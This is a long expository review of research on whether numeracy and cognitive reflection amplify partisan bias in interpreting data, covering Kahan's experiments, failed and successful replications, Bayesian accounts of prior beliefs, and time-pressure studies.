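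The experiment can't settle the matter, because its analysis included people's politics but not what they already thought about gun bans. Later evidence is mixed. Yu and Opfer repeated the experiment with 1,000 people and found motivated numeracy when they sorted participants by prior attitude to gun control, but not by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues found that people read tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after controlling for prior beliefs, but numeracy made no difference to this effect. Wanting a particular result may therefore affect how people read political data, but we don't need it to explain why skill would make the bias worse.

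Selective checking is a problem whether a wish or an expectation causes it. Suppose a reader checks every result that looks unwelcome, never makes a mistake when she checks, and accepts every result that looks welcome. She will conclude that both gun tables support her side, although they support opposite conclusions. A reader who always takes the shortcut will misread both tables, but he will think that one of them counts against him. The selective checker will misread only one table, but her mistake will favour what she already thinks.

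This depends on data that mislead at a glance. Kahan and colleagues point out that in real life the shortcuts might still give the right answer. When they do, a skilled reader who checks an unwelcome result will find that it is correct and will have to face it.

### What a false belief costs the person who holds it

Kahan and colleagues also argue that the bias can benefit the person who has it, since a citizen's mistakes about policy do him no harm, while disagreeing with his group may lose him friends or income. They use the term "expressive rationality" for forming beliefs that show loyalty to a group for such reasons. They stress that this is rational only for the individual. It may harm the group as a whole, yet no single member can improve matters by changing his mind.

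If this argument is right, skilled reasoners should be more biased than other people. People don't need numeracy to know what their group believes, but they do need it to find a respectable argument for that belief in a table of numbers.

The economist Bryan Caplan, commenting on Econlib (2016) about a dispute over surveys that pay people for correct answers, remarked that his book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* had already made many of the same points. Some researchers believe that unpaid partisan answers exaggerate how far the parties disagree. Kahan replied that payment gives people a reason to be accurate that they don't have in ordinary political life, so the paid answers are the artificial ones. This is a fair point about voters. But if money does make people more accurate, the bias depends on how little their mistakes usually harm them, and it might be weaker in a ruler, whose mistaken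 beliefs can damage his own plans.

The argument fits the experiment less well. Participants answered an online survey, and presumably no friend or colleague would ever learn what they had said about an invented study, so they had nothing to lose by reading the table correctly. Kahan can reply that the bias is unconscious, and that people who protect their standing every day will do so out of habit even when nobody is watching. This is plausible, but it means the size of the social penalty in a situation may be a poor predictor of how biased people will be in it.

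The bias can also harm the individual. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre give the example of American conservatives who refused Covid vaccines after scepticism about them had become a mark of loyalty. For some of them, acting on this false belief could be fatal. The example is consistent with the claim that people protect beliefs their group values, and it suggests that they may do so even at serious personal risk. It also weakens the assumption that a ruler would reason well simply because he had a lot to lose.

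Kahan and colleagues expect this pattern to be rare, because few factual questions become marks of group identity. Besides antibiotics, their examples of questions that haven't become so are the health risks of mobile phone radiation and the advantages of a common currency over barter. They expect skilled people to use their skill to reach better conclusions on such questions. The results for most topics in Pennycook and colleagues' survey suggest that they do.

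If this is right, better teaching of science and statistics will not end political disputes over facts. Kahan and colleagues instead recommend trying to keep factual questions from becoming tests of loyalty. They allow that some habits of mind may protect people from the bias, but think these habits are uncommon and distinct from numeracy, cognitive reflection and scientific knowledge. Their claim about rarity also describes the American public, most of whom belong to no movement with an official position on every subject. Many more factual questions could become tests of loyalty in a party that requires its members to accept a doctrine about history or economics.

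## Attempts to repeat the experiment

Researchers tried at least ten times before 2023 to replicate the motivated numeracy finding. Stagnaro and colleagues counted one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. An attempt counts as a failure if partisan bias did not increase with numeracy, even if the bias itself was clear. Defenders of the original experiment replied that the failed replications were poor tests, and Stagnaro and colleagues designed a large American study to address this criticism.

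### A small sample of students

In 2017, Ballarini and Sloman reported the earliest failed replication. They gave 76 undergraduates at Brown University nine problems each. Six were political, including one on gun control and one on whether anti-bias training for police reduces shootings of minority civilians. The other three were neutral, including the skin cream problem. Some students had to choose among competing interpretations of the data before answering, while the rest answered directly, as in the original experiment.

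Ballarini and Sloman excluded the three scatterplot problems, because nearly everyone solved them, and the problem about taxing coal, because few students had strong views on it. For their main analysis they also dropped 21 students who had not seen at least one welcome, one unwelcome and one neutral answer, which left 55. Their performance depended on whether the correct answer was welcome, unwelcome or neutral (P = 0.008), but there was no sign that this pattern varied with numeracy (P = 0.944). A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect. Among the students who simply answered, the gap between welcome and unwelcome problems was 25 percentage points for the more numerate and 26 for the less numerate.

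Kahan and Ellen Peters, another of the original authors, replied the same year. According to Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, they objected that the study had too few people to detect the effect and differed from the original in other relevant ways. The psychologist Mark Brandt explained the objection in more detail in a guest post on Kahan's website. Only 1% of the Brown students called themselves conservative, too few to show much about how conservatives reason. The students were also unusually good with numbers. They averaged 6.25 out of 9 on their numeracy test, whereas Kahan's participants had averaged 3.7 on a similar one. Ballarini and Sloman had given each student several problems, which helps in comparing one problem with another, but Brandt pointed out that this doesn't make up for the lack of conservatives and low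 scorers.

The complaint is fair, because among the students who simply answered, the more numerate ones did not do reliably better even on the neutral problems (P = 0.13). Few people doubt that numeracy helps with a table about skin cream, and a study that can't detect this effect is unlikely to detect a change in the size of a bias. Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged that their sample may have been too small.

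### Why it takes so many people

Motivated numeracy is what statisticians call an interaction, which means that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. A simple model of the experiment looks like this:

chance of a right answer = a + b × C + c × N + d × C × N

C is 1 if the right answer is concordant and 0 if it is discordant, and N is a person's numeracy, measured from the average. The number b is the political bias of a person with average numeracy. Each step up in numeracy helps by c on a discordant table and by c + d on a concordant one. If d, the interaction, is zero, numeracy helps equally on both kinds of table and the bias is the same at every level of numeracy. If d is positive, the bias grows with numeracy. In Kahan's data, the interaction is the 20-point increase in bias between less numerate and highly numerate partisans.

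Suppose 400 people each read one table, half of them a concordant one and half a discordant one, and about half of them interpret it correctly. The difference between the two groups of 200 has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. To test whether that difference is larger among numerate people, we have to split each group in two and compare four groups of 100, which raises the margin of error to roughly 20 points. Reducing it to 10 again would take 1,600 people, assuming half of them were highly numerate. Only about a tenth of Kahan's participants were, which makes the comparison even less precise.

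A study can easily be large enough to detect the bias but far too small to show whether it grows with cognitive sophistication. This makes many of the failed replications weaker evidence against the original finding, but the original experiment's estimate also had a wide margin of error. When an imprecise study finds a statistically significant effect, its estimate of that effect is likely to be too large.

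### Other countries and other tables

Swedish researchers had already tried the task on 1,015 adults in December 2016, with refugees as the topic instead of guns. Their tables gave invented figures on whether crime had risen or fallen in Norwegian communities that took in refugees. They divided people by whether they thought of themselves more as Swedes or as citizens of the world. When the table showed that refugees had increased crime, 69% of the nationally minded and just over 50% of the globally minded read it correctly. When it showed that refugees had reduced crime, 42% of the nationally minded and 62% of the globally minded did.

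The bias was therefore about equally large in both directions, and it did not grow with numeracy. For the table where crime had risen, it looked somewhat smaller among numerate people, though the evidence for this was weak (P = 0.066). This experiment is one of the six failures, and it had far more participants and a far wider variety of opinion than the one at Brown.

The independent success came from Australia, where Nurse and Grant reported in 2020 finding motivated numeracy in how people perceive the risks of climate change. Stagnaro and colleagues accept it as a replication. One success in ten is weak evidence by itself, because even if the effect didn't exist, ten studies would have about a one in five chance of producing at least one significant result in the predicted direction. According to Baker and colleagues, Kahan's own group reported similar results from a large online sample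 in 2017, but that was not an independent test.

Baker and colleagues recruited 1,202 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person six problems. Two had a right answer that liberals would like, two had one that conservatives would like, and two were not political. The political topics included gun control, climate change and the health insurance reform known as Obamacare. Some participants got easy numbers with the totals filled in, and others got hard numbers without totals. People did worse when the right answer went against their politics, at every level of numeracy and difficulty. More numerate people did better on every kind of problem.

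Baker and colleagues reported that they had made a mistake in constructing their tables. In the original experiment, both common shortcuts led to the wrong answer, but in all of Baker and colleagues' tables, looking only at the top row gave the right one. In one of their hard tables, for example, 25 people who used the skin cream got better and 7 got worse, while 32 of those who didn't use it got better and 18 got worse. Someone who looks only at the top row will think the cream works, which is correct, since 78% of its users improved, compared with 64% of the others.

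Kahan thinks numerate people go wrong by accepting a first impression that is welcome but false. Baker's participants seldom had the chance to make that error, so their results are weak evidence about whether numerate people are prone to it. But the results do raise another difficulty for Kahan. If partisans misread data only because they stop at a misleading first impression, the bias should have nearly disappeared when a glance was enough to get the right answer, and it didn't. Baker and colleagues suggest that some people may have knowingly given a wrong answer, or may have relied on their existing beliefs about the world instead of the table, neither of which would require any skill with numbers.

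*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) reports a stricter kind of test. Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they collect the data, so they can't pick whichever analysis gives the result they want. Other authors disagree about how to classify the outcome. Stagnaro and colleagues put it among the mixed results, but Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list it among the studies that did not find the effect. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), three of the replication's five authors, writing with Maguire, say that a recent preregistered replication failed to find evidence for the pattern, almost certainly meaning their own.

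Stagnaro and colleagues count that Covid study as a failure too, along with another preregistered study, *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, by Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina. By then the failures came from several countries and covered several topics, but none had used the large, representative sample of ordinary Americans that Kahan and his co-authors considered essential.

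### A sample that met the objection

To meet this condition, Stagnaro and colleagues used AmeriSpeak, a survey panel whose members are chosen at random from the American population, unlike samples of students or online workers, who are recruited because they are easy to reach. One of the original authors confirmed to them that the panel was representative enough to answer the earlier criticism. They preregistered the study and, in January 2022, collected answers from 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original experiment.

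Each participant was randomly assigned one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants first gave their own position and then answered nine numeracy questions. They then read about a study comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that hadn't, and decided whether the policy had increased or decreased an outcome such as gun deaths. The tables contained the same numbers as Kahan's, so the shortcuts were as misleading as before.

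People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result was concordant (P < 0.001). The same increase in numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 points on concordant tables and 11.0 points on discordant ones. The estimated interaction between numeracy and concordance was 0.2 percentage points (P = 0.94). Stagnaro and colleagues also found no sign of an interaction when they looked at liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans separately.

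This P value is almost the same as the one from the Brown students, but it is much stronger evidence against an effect as large as Kahan's. The Brown study had only 55 students, so it could have missed a large interaction even with a P value of 0.944. With 2,355 people, this study would very likely have detected an effect as large as Kahan's, though a much smaller one could still exist.

The results for gun control alone are less conclusive, since each topic had only about 470 participants, but they don't support the original claim. Concordance made a difference of 19.2 points among people in the lower half for numeracy (P = 0.001) and only 1.9 points among those in the upper half (P = 0.806), so the bias seemed to shrink with skill. But this interaction was not statistically significant (P = 0.089), and it doesn't establish that numeracy protects people from bias about guns. Taxation was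 the only topic where the pattern resembled Kahan's, and that result wasn't significant either (P = 0.069). A couple of results like these are unsurprising in a study that tests five topics.

Asking people for their position beforehand seems unlikely to explain the result, though a defender of the original study might object that it put them on their guard. If it had made them more careful to be fair, it should have reduced the bias, and to hide the interaction it would have had to do so only among the numerate. Some bias clearly remained, and it did not depend much on what people already thought about the policy's effects. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for those prior beliefs, concordance still made a difference of 8.1 points.

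Partisan bias in reading data is therefore better supported than Kahan's claim that numeracy makes it worse. The bias has appeared in Sweden, among online workers, among students and in a representative American sample. The claim about numeracy rests on the original experiment, Kahan's own repetition and the Australian study, and it failed in the best test so far. The bias also seems smaller than it first appeared. Kahan's estimates were 25 and 45 points, compared with 9.3 in the later study. The difference is considerable, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because Kahan's were for people with clear political leanings.

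The later result is more encouraging for a committed political group than the original experiment. If it is right, members who become better at interpreting numbers will improve as much on unwelcome data as on welcome data, but their bias will stay the same. The group could become much more competent and still make more of its mistakes in its own favour, and if its members share an ideology, those mistakes will all favour the same side.

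### Climate policy in Britain

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, tested the claim in Britain with a different design. They showed each person two tables of misleading numbers like Kahan's, one in which stricter regulation had reduced carbon dioxide emissions and one in which it had increased them. This let the researchers measure how far each person favoured one conclusion over the other and compare that with their prior opinion of such regulation.

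In the first study, with 556 people, those who favoured regulation were slightly more likely to conclude that it worked (r = 0.09). This tendency looked stronger among more numerate people, but the interaction was not statistically significant (P = 0.073). Hutmacher and colleagues called the result inconclusive and preregistered a second study with 1,198 people. The tendency was about as strong (r = 0.11), but there was no sign of an interaction with numeracy (P = 0.907). In both studies, more numerate people were better at recognising that the two tables showed opposite results.

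The bias here was so weak that there was little for numeracy to amplify, and a small change would have been hard to detect. However, Hutmacher and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on mask mandates, with the same design, in which the link between attitude and bias was much stronger (r = 0.34), and numeracy did not affect that link either. In the British studies, people's attitude to the regulation itself predicted their bias, but their left-right position did not.

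### Measuring the bias in each person

All of these experiments use one type of puzzle, and most of them infer bias by comparing groups. To score each individual, Stolp, Finn and colleagues adapted signal detection theory in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (2026). This method measures how well someone tells signal from noise separately from which way they lean when unsure. They asked Germans to judge factual claims about climate and energy, and about migration and security, as true or false. The final test had 20 claims, and the correct response suited the left for half of them and the right for the other half. One false claim was that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year. Rejecting it is correct and suits people who think the climate problem is exaggerated.

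The bias score compares a person's accuracy on the two halves:

bias = z(share correct where the truth suits the right) − z(share correct where the truth suits the left)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. Someone who is 80% accurate when the truth favors the political right and 60% accurate when it favors the left scores 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59, which indicates a right-wing bias. Someone equally accurate in both cases scores 0, however many mistakes they make.

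In their main sample of 1,359 people, Stolp and colleagues compared the size of each person's bias, regardless of its direction, with their level of education and their score on a quiz about current politics. People who knew more about politics were slightly more biased (r = 0.15, P < 0.001), but education was unrelated to bias (r = 0.01). The link with political knowledge was weaker for claims about migration and security (r = 0.05). Stolp and colleagues conclude that bias has no consistent relation to knowledge, though they note that their imperfect measures probably made the links look weaker than they are.

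The study did not measure numeracy, so it has no direct bearing on Kahan's claim. It is closer to the experiments by Taber and Lodge, in which students who knew more about politics judged arguments with more bias. The positive correlation is in the same direction as their result, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation between people. It also need not come from motivated reasoning, because the test measures which facts people accept, and that may reflect where they get their news.

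Stolp and colleagues found that people's values predicted their bias much better than their knowledge did. Answers to questions about the environment, tradition, immigration, security and solidarity accounted for 44% of the variation in bias, after allowing for age and sex. Adding the party that people identified with raised this by only 2 percentage points. The influences of values and party are easier to separate in Germany than in the United States, because Germany has a multi-party system in which people with similar values often support different parties. However, the comparison may overstate the importance of values, because some of the values questions were close to the facts being tested. For example, whether people say they worry about climate change partly indicates which claims about the climate they are likely to believe.

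## Whether skilled reasoners protect an identity or rely on what they already believe

Experiments on political bias usually sort people by party or outlook, but besides having different loyalties, liberals and conservatives follow different news and hold different beliefs about, say, whether gun bans reduce crime. When an experimenter reverses the result of an invented study so that it suits the other party, this also changes which group's existing beliefs the result matches. Conservatives who find fault with a result that suits liberals may be protecting their place among conservatives, or they may doubt it for the same reason that anyone doubts a surprising claim.

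Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this undermines the usual experiments. Reversing the evidence changes political motivation along with other things that could affect people's reasoning. Randomization doesn't remove the problem, because researchers can randomly assign the result someone reads but not the party they support or their prior beliefs.

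Kahan's 2013 experiment on cognitive reflection doesn't separate protecting an identity from relying on prior beliefs. Participants took the cognitive reflection test and then judged how well it measured open-minded, reflective thinking. Some had read that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. Liberals rated the test more highly when told that believers in climate change scored higher, and conservatives when told that sceptics did. The difference was largest among people who had scored highest themselves. Kahan took this as a sign that reflective people use their skill to protect their identity. But a liberal who already thinks climate sceptics are closed-minded has a reason to distrust any test on which they score as open-minded, whether or not she cares what other liberals think of her.

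### Distrusting a study without a motive

Suppose a sound study of a policy gets the right answer 90% of the time, while an unsound one gets it half the time. Before anyone reads a particular study, it is equally likely to be sound or unsound. The study reports that the policy fails.

One reader was 90% sure that the policy works. From her point of view, a sound study had only an 18% chance of reporting failure (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while an unsound one had a 50% chance. By Bayes' rule, she should now think:

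P(sound | reports failure) = (0.5 × 0.18) / (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 26%

Another reader was only 10% sure that the policy works. He gave a sound study an 82% chance of reporting failure, so by the same calculation he concludes that this one is 62% likely to be sound. The two readers disagree sharply about the quality of the same study, even though both want only to be right.

The believer can judge evidence unequally and still be corrected by it, because the study must still lower her confidence that the policy works. A study of unknown quality has a 30% chance of reporting failure if the policy works and a 70% chance if it fails. When the study reports failure, both readers should therefore multiply their odds that the policy works by 3/7. The believer's confidence falls from 90% to about 79%, and the doubter's from 10% to about 5%.

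*Reasoning about climate change* (2023) counts an effect of political identity as evidence for motivated reasoning only if the effect remains after researchers control for prior beliefs.

People can also learn from evidence that they rate harshly. In her 1987 caffeine study, Kunda asked participants how likely they were to get the disease that the article described. As Tappin, Pennycook and Rand note in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), the women who drank a lot of coffee had moved substantially towards the article's conclusion, even though they found the article unconvincing.

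### Measuring beliefs as well as party

Asking people what they believe before showing them the evidence helps separate the effect of political identity from that of prior beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) did this in three studies that used the standard design, reported in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Political identity affected how people judged evidence even after the researchers controlled for prior factual beliefs, but it did not affect cognitively sophisticated people more than others. Sophisticated people fairly consistently gave more weight to their prior beliefs than others did.

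Tappin described an earlier, five-study version of this work in his doctoral thesis, *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation* (2018). Two of those studies repeated Kahan's 2013 experiment with a different test of open-mindedness. Participants did not take this test, so their opinion of their own performance could not affect their answers. They also said whether they thought people who believe in climate change or people who are sceptical of it were more open-minded. This question was hidden among nine similar ones, such as whether women are more open-minded than men.

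In the first of these studies, with 1,215 online workers, reflective people did not judge the test in a significantly more partisan way than others (P = 0.74), but they did rely more on their prior beliefs (P = 0.025). The other study had 2,060 participants and a sample closer to the American population. There, reflective people did judge the test in a more partisan way, as Kahan had found (P = 0.004). Once Tappin included prior beliefs in the analysis, the estimated link between reflection and partisan judgement shrank by about two-fifths and was no longer significant (P = 0.11). The link between reflection and reliance on prior beliefs was only just significant (P = 0.049).

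These results are weaker than they may sound. The estimate shrank by two-fifths, so most of it remained, and Tappin himself warns that imperfect measures of belief and identity make this kind of comparison unreliable. The pattern also differed between studies. In the first, it came mainly from people who thought climate sceptics were more open-minded, and in the second, from people who thought believers were. The belief that one's own side is more open-minded is also hard to separate from loyalty to that side.

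The 2016 presidential election made it easier to separate what people wanted from what they already believed, because many expected the candidate they disliked to win. Tappin and two colleagues recruited supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton so that about half expected their own candidate to lose. Participants then read either that some recent polls favoured Clinton or that some favoured Trump, and said again who they thought would win. Among the 811 people analysed, those who read that their preferred candidate was ahead shifted their predictions further towards the polls than those who read that their candidate was behind. Whether the polls matched participants' earlier expectations had little separate effect.

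That is good evidence that desires influence beliefs even when expectations point the other way. But expectations mattered more when participants rated how informative polls are. On a seven-point scale, they rated polls 0.5 points higher when the result suited their desires and 0.8 points higher when it matched their expectations. Which influence looks stronger therefore depends on the measure, since participants' revised beliefs reflected almost only their desires.

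Tappin later obtained reflection scores from unrelated studies for 443 of the participants. Strong expectations affected opinions of polls more among the more reflective participants, though mainly among the 114 people who had expected Trump to win. More reflective participants did not give more weight to their hopes, and they seemed to give less after Tappin controlled for expectations (P = 0.006). Hoping that a candidate wins isn't quite the same as wanting to stay in good standing with a group, so this is only an indirect test of identity-protective cognition.

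Reflective people also seem to use their beliefs differently from less reflective people when politics is absent. Tappin describes logic experiments by Trippas and colleagues in which participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises, using statements such as "some animals are cats". People with high reflection scores were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion contradicted what they believed. Among people with low scores, believing the conclusion made little difference to how well they did this. This resembles the skin cream and gun control experiment, where numerate people did best when their first impression was unwelcome. Tappin suggests that prior beliefs may explain that result too, though he calls this conjecture.

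### How people revise their beliefs

All of these studies except the election one measured how people judged evidence, but polarization concerns what they end up believing. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues compared people's final beliefs with those Bayes' rule required. They recruited 501 Americans online for one experiment and 1,004 for another. Each participant saw 16 political statements, half of which would favour the Democrats if true and half the Republicans. One false statement was that only 10 cents of every dollar from the Clinton Foundation goes to charitable causes.

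Participants said how likely each statement was to be true and then saw the word "true" or "false". In the first experiment, they knew that this signal was right two times out of three. After seeing all 16 statements, they gave each one a new probability. Someone who had said 60% and then saw "true" should have moved to 75%, so a new answer of 80% was 5 points too high.

People who scored higher on a seven-question reflection test ended up closer to the correct figure. The rank correlation between test scores and the size of errors was a modest −0.20. The correlation was absent in a control version that hid the signals, so the result wasn't simply due to reflective people giving steadier answers.

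Reflective people in the experiment responded more strongly than others to welcome signals and less strongly to unwelcome ones. This looks like a sophistication effect, but their responses were closer to Bayes' rule in both cases. Less reflective people had moved too little after welcome signals and too far after unwelcome ones, as if they were biased against their own party. Tappin and colleagues suspect that the less reflective participants' answers were just noisier. Most people start out thinking that claims favourable to their party are probably true, which leaves more room for a random change to go down than up.

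In the second experiment, participants judged for themselves how reliable the signals were, and the researchers used each person's judgement to calculate what that person should believe. Everyone now changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule required. More reflective people again came closer to the rule (rank correlation −0.18), and the most reflective responded about equally to welcome and unwelcome signals.

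This is good evidence that reflective people are better at combining a belief with a piece of news, but it doesn't establish that they judge political arguments more fairly. The news was a single word, so a skilled person couldn't find a flaw in it that others would miss. If people in the second experiment distrusted signals for partisan reasons, the calculation could also have treated their distrust as legitimate, even though in Kahan's theory the bias lies in how much weight people give to evidence. None of the statements concerned an entrenched conflict such as gun control, and Tappin and colleagues accept that the sophistication effect may appear only on such issues.

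Participants in the second experiment also rated the accuracy of each signal, which is closer to what Kahan measured. When Tappin analysed these ratings in his thesis, reflective people seemed to judge signals in a more partisan way (P = 0.029), but the pattern disappeared once he accounted for how strongly each person had believed or disbelieved the statement beforehand (P = 0.82). He had not planned this analysis in advance, but it is the clearest case of prior beliefs explaining an apparent link between reflection and partisanship.

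### Where prior beliefs come from

Defenders of the motivated account can reply that loyalty may have produced the prior belief. A liberal may believe that gun bans work because for years she accepted studies that supported bans and looked for flaws in studies that didn't, or because she chose liberal news outlets. Controlling for her prior belief would then remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

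In Kahan's own model of political reasoning, identity influences how people judge evidence both directly and indirectly, by shaping what they already believe. Tappin's data count against the idea that skill strengthens the direct influence, but he concedes that they can't rule out that it strengthens the indirect one. The philosopher Daniel Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, also defends the theory that support for a party motivates people to adopt biased beliefs, typically ones that reflect well on the party.

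The Bayesian account is also too permissive if researchers can choose the prior belief afterwards, because almost any reaction to evidence is rational given some prior. Readers have most reason to doubt a surprising study when they can't check how the researchers carried it out. Prior beliefs are a weaker defence when readers can judge the quality of an argument themselves. Yet *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments in which people's beliefs about a political topic affected their ratings of arguments more than the arguments' quality did.

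People can also misuse a prior belief without any motive. In the example above, the believer should have reduced her trust in the study to 26% and her confidence in the policy to 79%, as two results of the same calculation. Suppose she instead lowers her trust in the study first, then uses that lower trust to work out how far to change her mind about the policy. She has now counted her prior belief twice, and her confidence falls only to 85%. If an equally good study then reports that the policy works, she makes the same mistake in the other direction and rises to 94%. The two studies should have cancelled out and left her at 90%, but her error in reasoning has entrenched her belief.

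### How to tell the two apart

The table shows how confident three readers would be that the policy works. All of them start at 90%, and each new study is independent of the others and equally likely to be sound or unsound.

| How the reader treats the studies | After one study against | After three against | After five against | After one against and one in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 79% | 41% | 12% | 90% |
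| Counts her prior belief twice | 85% | 67% | 30% | 94% |
| Ignores every unwelcome study | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

After one study on each side, the reader who counts her belief twice looks almost the same as the one who ignores unwelcome results. It would therefore be hard to distinguish them in an experiment like that of Lord and colleagues, in which everyone saw evidence on both sides. Several unwelcome studies in a row would separate them clearly, because the reader who relies too heavily on her beliefs would change her mind slowly and the one who protects her conclusion never would. Real people are probably less extreme than the second reader, but if they give up a conclusion only when they run out of arguments for it, as Kunda thought, a skilled reasoner would keep it longest.

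Researchers can also try to change the motive while leaving the belief alone. Vittorio Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that only such experiments can settle the question, but he argues that nobody has yet done one cleanly. One approach is to randomly assign people to have their political identity threatened or affirmed. Tappin considers this promising but reports that attempts have had mixed results.

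Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, randomized which party's endorsements people saw and when they saw them. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive information should not affect what they finally believe. But if learning that her party supports a ballot measure gives a voter a motive to defend it, she should treat whatever she reads afterwards differently. An effect of order would show that people depart from Bayes' rule, but not necessarily that they have a motive. A reader with no such motive who counts her existing belief twice would also end up slightly more confident if the study supporting that belief came first.

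A more decisive test starts from a person's own best guess. Suppose she states a crime rate that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. A source of unknown reliability then tells her the true figure is higher or lower. Her beliefs give her no reason to trust one message more than the other, so if she puts more trust in the one that suits her politics, the most likely explanation is a motive. Experiments with this design have found such a preference on topics including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. Together with the election study, and with the bias that remained in Stagnaro and colleagues' data after they controlled for prior beliefs, these results make it hard to explain partisan bias by prior beliefs alone, though the case that skill strengthens the motive is much weaker.

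The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Someone who relies on her prior beliefs needs more good evidence, which skill should help her use. If she is protecting an identity, more evidence may only give her more to argue against, and she may need a way to change her mind without losing her place in the group.

However, even a perfect Bayesian can be impossible to correct if her prior beliefs include a theory about her critics. Suppose she is 90% confident that a policy works, and all her unwelcome news about it comes from one institute. She thinks the institute is equally likely to be honest and right 90% of the time, or hostile and certain to report failure whatever the facts. Its first unfavourable report lowers her confidence to 84%. After ten such reports, her confidence is back up to 87%, because even if the policy had failed, an honest institute would probably have reported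 a success by mistake at least once. Further unfavourable reports would bring her closer to 90% again. A ruling group whose ideology teaches that its critics are enemies could reason this way without error, and would need evidence from a source it already trusted to change its mind.

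## Experiments that make people think longer or more easily

Most of the studies so far compare people who differ in skill. But when a group reflects on its values with good advisers, the same people think for longer and with more help, which might have a different effect. Bago, Rand and Pennycook point out in *Reasoning about climate change* that people who score high on cognitive reflection also tend to have different knowledge and first intuitions. If they are more polarized, their extra thinking may not be the reason. To learn what extra thinking does, researchers have to change how much randomly chosen people think.

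Getting people to think longer, or making the thinking easier, can make them more accurate without making them less biased. Suppose partisans correctly read 60% of the tables that support their views and 40% of those that contradict them. If help raises these figures to 75% and 55%, accuracy improves but the gap is still 20 points. If help raises them to 65% and 60%, accuracy improves less but bias falls more, because the gap shrinks to 5 points.

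### Taking time away

Preventing people from thinking is easier than making them think, so several experiments compare hurried people with unhurried ones. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, showed 1,012 online workers 16 political headlines from social media. Half the headlines were true, and half favoured each party. About 600 participants had seven seconds to say whether each headline was accurate, while also remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and answered without a time limit or a pattern to remember. The others answered only once, with neither restriction.

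After thinking again, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. They were more likely to believe headlines that suited their party, but this partisan bias was about as strong in their final answers as in their hurried ones (P = 0.96).

People who answered only once were more willing than hurried people to believe true headlines that favoured the other party, although Bago and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They also judged unwelcome headlines more accurately than people who had given a hurried answer first and then reconsidered it. People don't seem to completely undo a hasty judgement, even with unlimited time.

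Fabricated headlines are often absurd, so even a skilled partisan may find them hard to defend. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, therefore included misleading headlines about real events, such as one saying that Trump "Says Stupid Things On Fox". Among 1,973 Americans, the more reflective were no more likely than others to accept misleading headlines that suited their own party, and in most cases they were better at distinguishing these headlines from accurate ones. But the study compared more and less reflective people, so it supports the time-pressure experiment only indirectly.

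Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, tested how time pressure affects the way people interpret tables like those in the skin cream and gun control experiment. Each of their 1,211 Swedish participants read three tables. One showed that crime had fallen in communities that took in refugees, one showed that companies with gender quotas had performed worse, and one was about a skin lotion. Some participants had 45 seconds per table, and the others had no time limit.

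Nationally minded people were 14 percentage points less likely than globally minded people to read the refugee table correctly. People who valued equality in the labour market over free choice were 13 points less likely than others to read the quota table correctly. Neither gap appeared on the skin lotion table. Time pressure lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the refugee table and 7 or 8 points on the quota table, but it did not significantly change the bias on either.

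The estimates give no sign that more time reduced bias. On the quota table, each step towards equality on a six-point scale lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points without a time limit and by about 3 with one. This difference was not quite statistically significant, and it may have arisen because people who run out of time and choose at random show no bias. Strömbäck and colleagues also report that numeracy reduced the bias about refugees and increased the bias about quotas, but neither pattern was statistically significant in their regressions.

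### Making the answer easier to see

Experiments can also make the arithmetic easier. When Yu and Opfer repeated the gun control experiment, they showed some participants a diagram instead of a table. It had two lines of equal length, each coloured to show the share of cities where crime rose or fell, so people could compare the shares by eye. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. The lines helped no more with guns than with skin cream (P = 0.93), and numerate people favoured their existing opinions about as much in both formats.

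This is weak evidence that clearer presentation doesn't affect partisan bias. Participants' politics were only loosely related to their views on gun control (r = 0.24), so there may have been little partisan bias to remove. Many people evidently found the diagram confusing too, since 56% is not much better than guessing.

*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from Britain. In two experiments, with 974 and 1,004 people, some participants read invented figures on whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or reduced support for Islamic extremism. Others got the skin cream problem. Everyone tried their problem twice, with help the second time. In the first experiment, the help was a written explanation that showed how to turn the counts into percentages and gave the percentages.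 In the second experiment, the table itself included the percentages.

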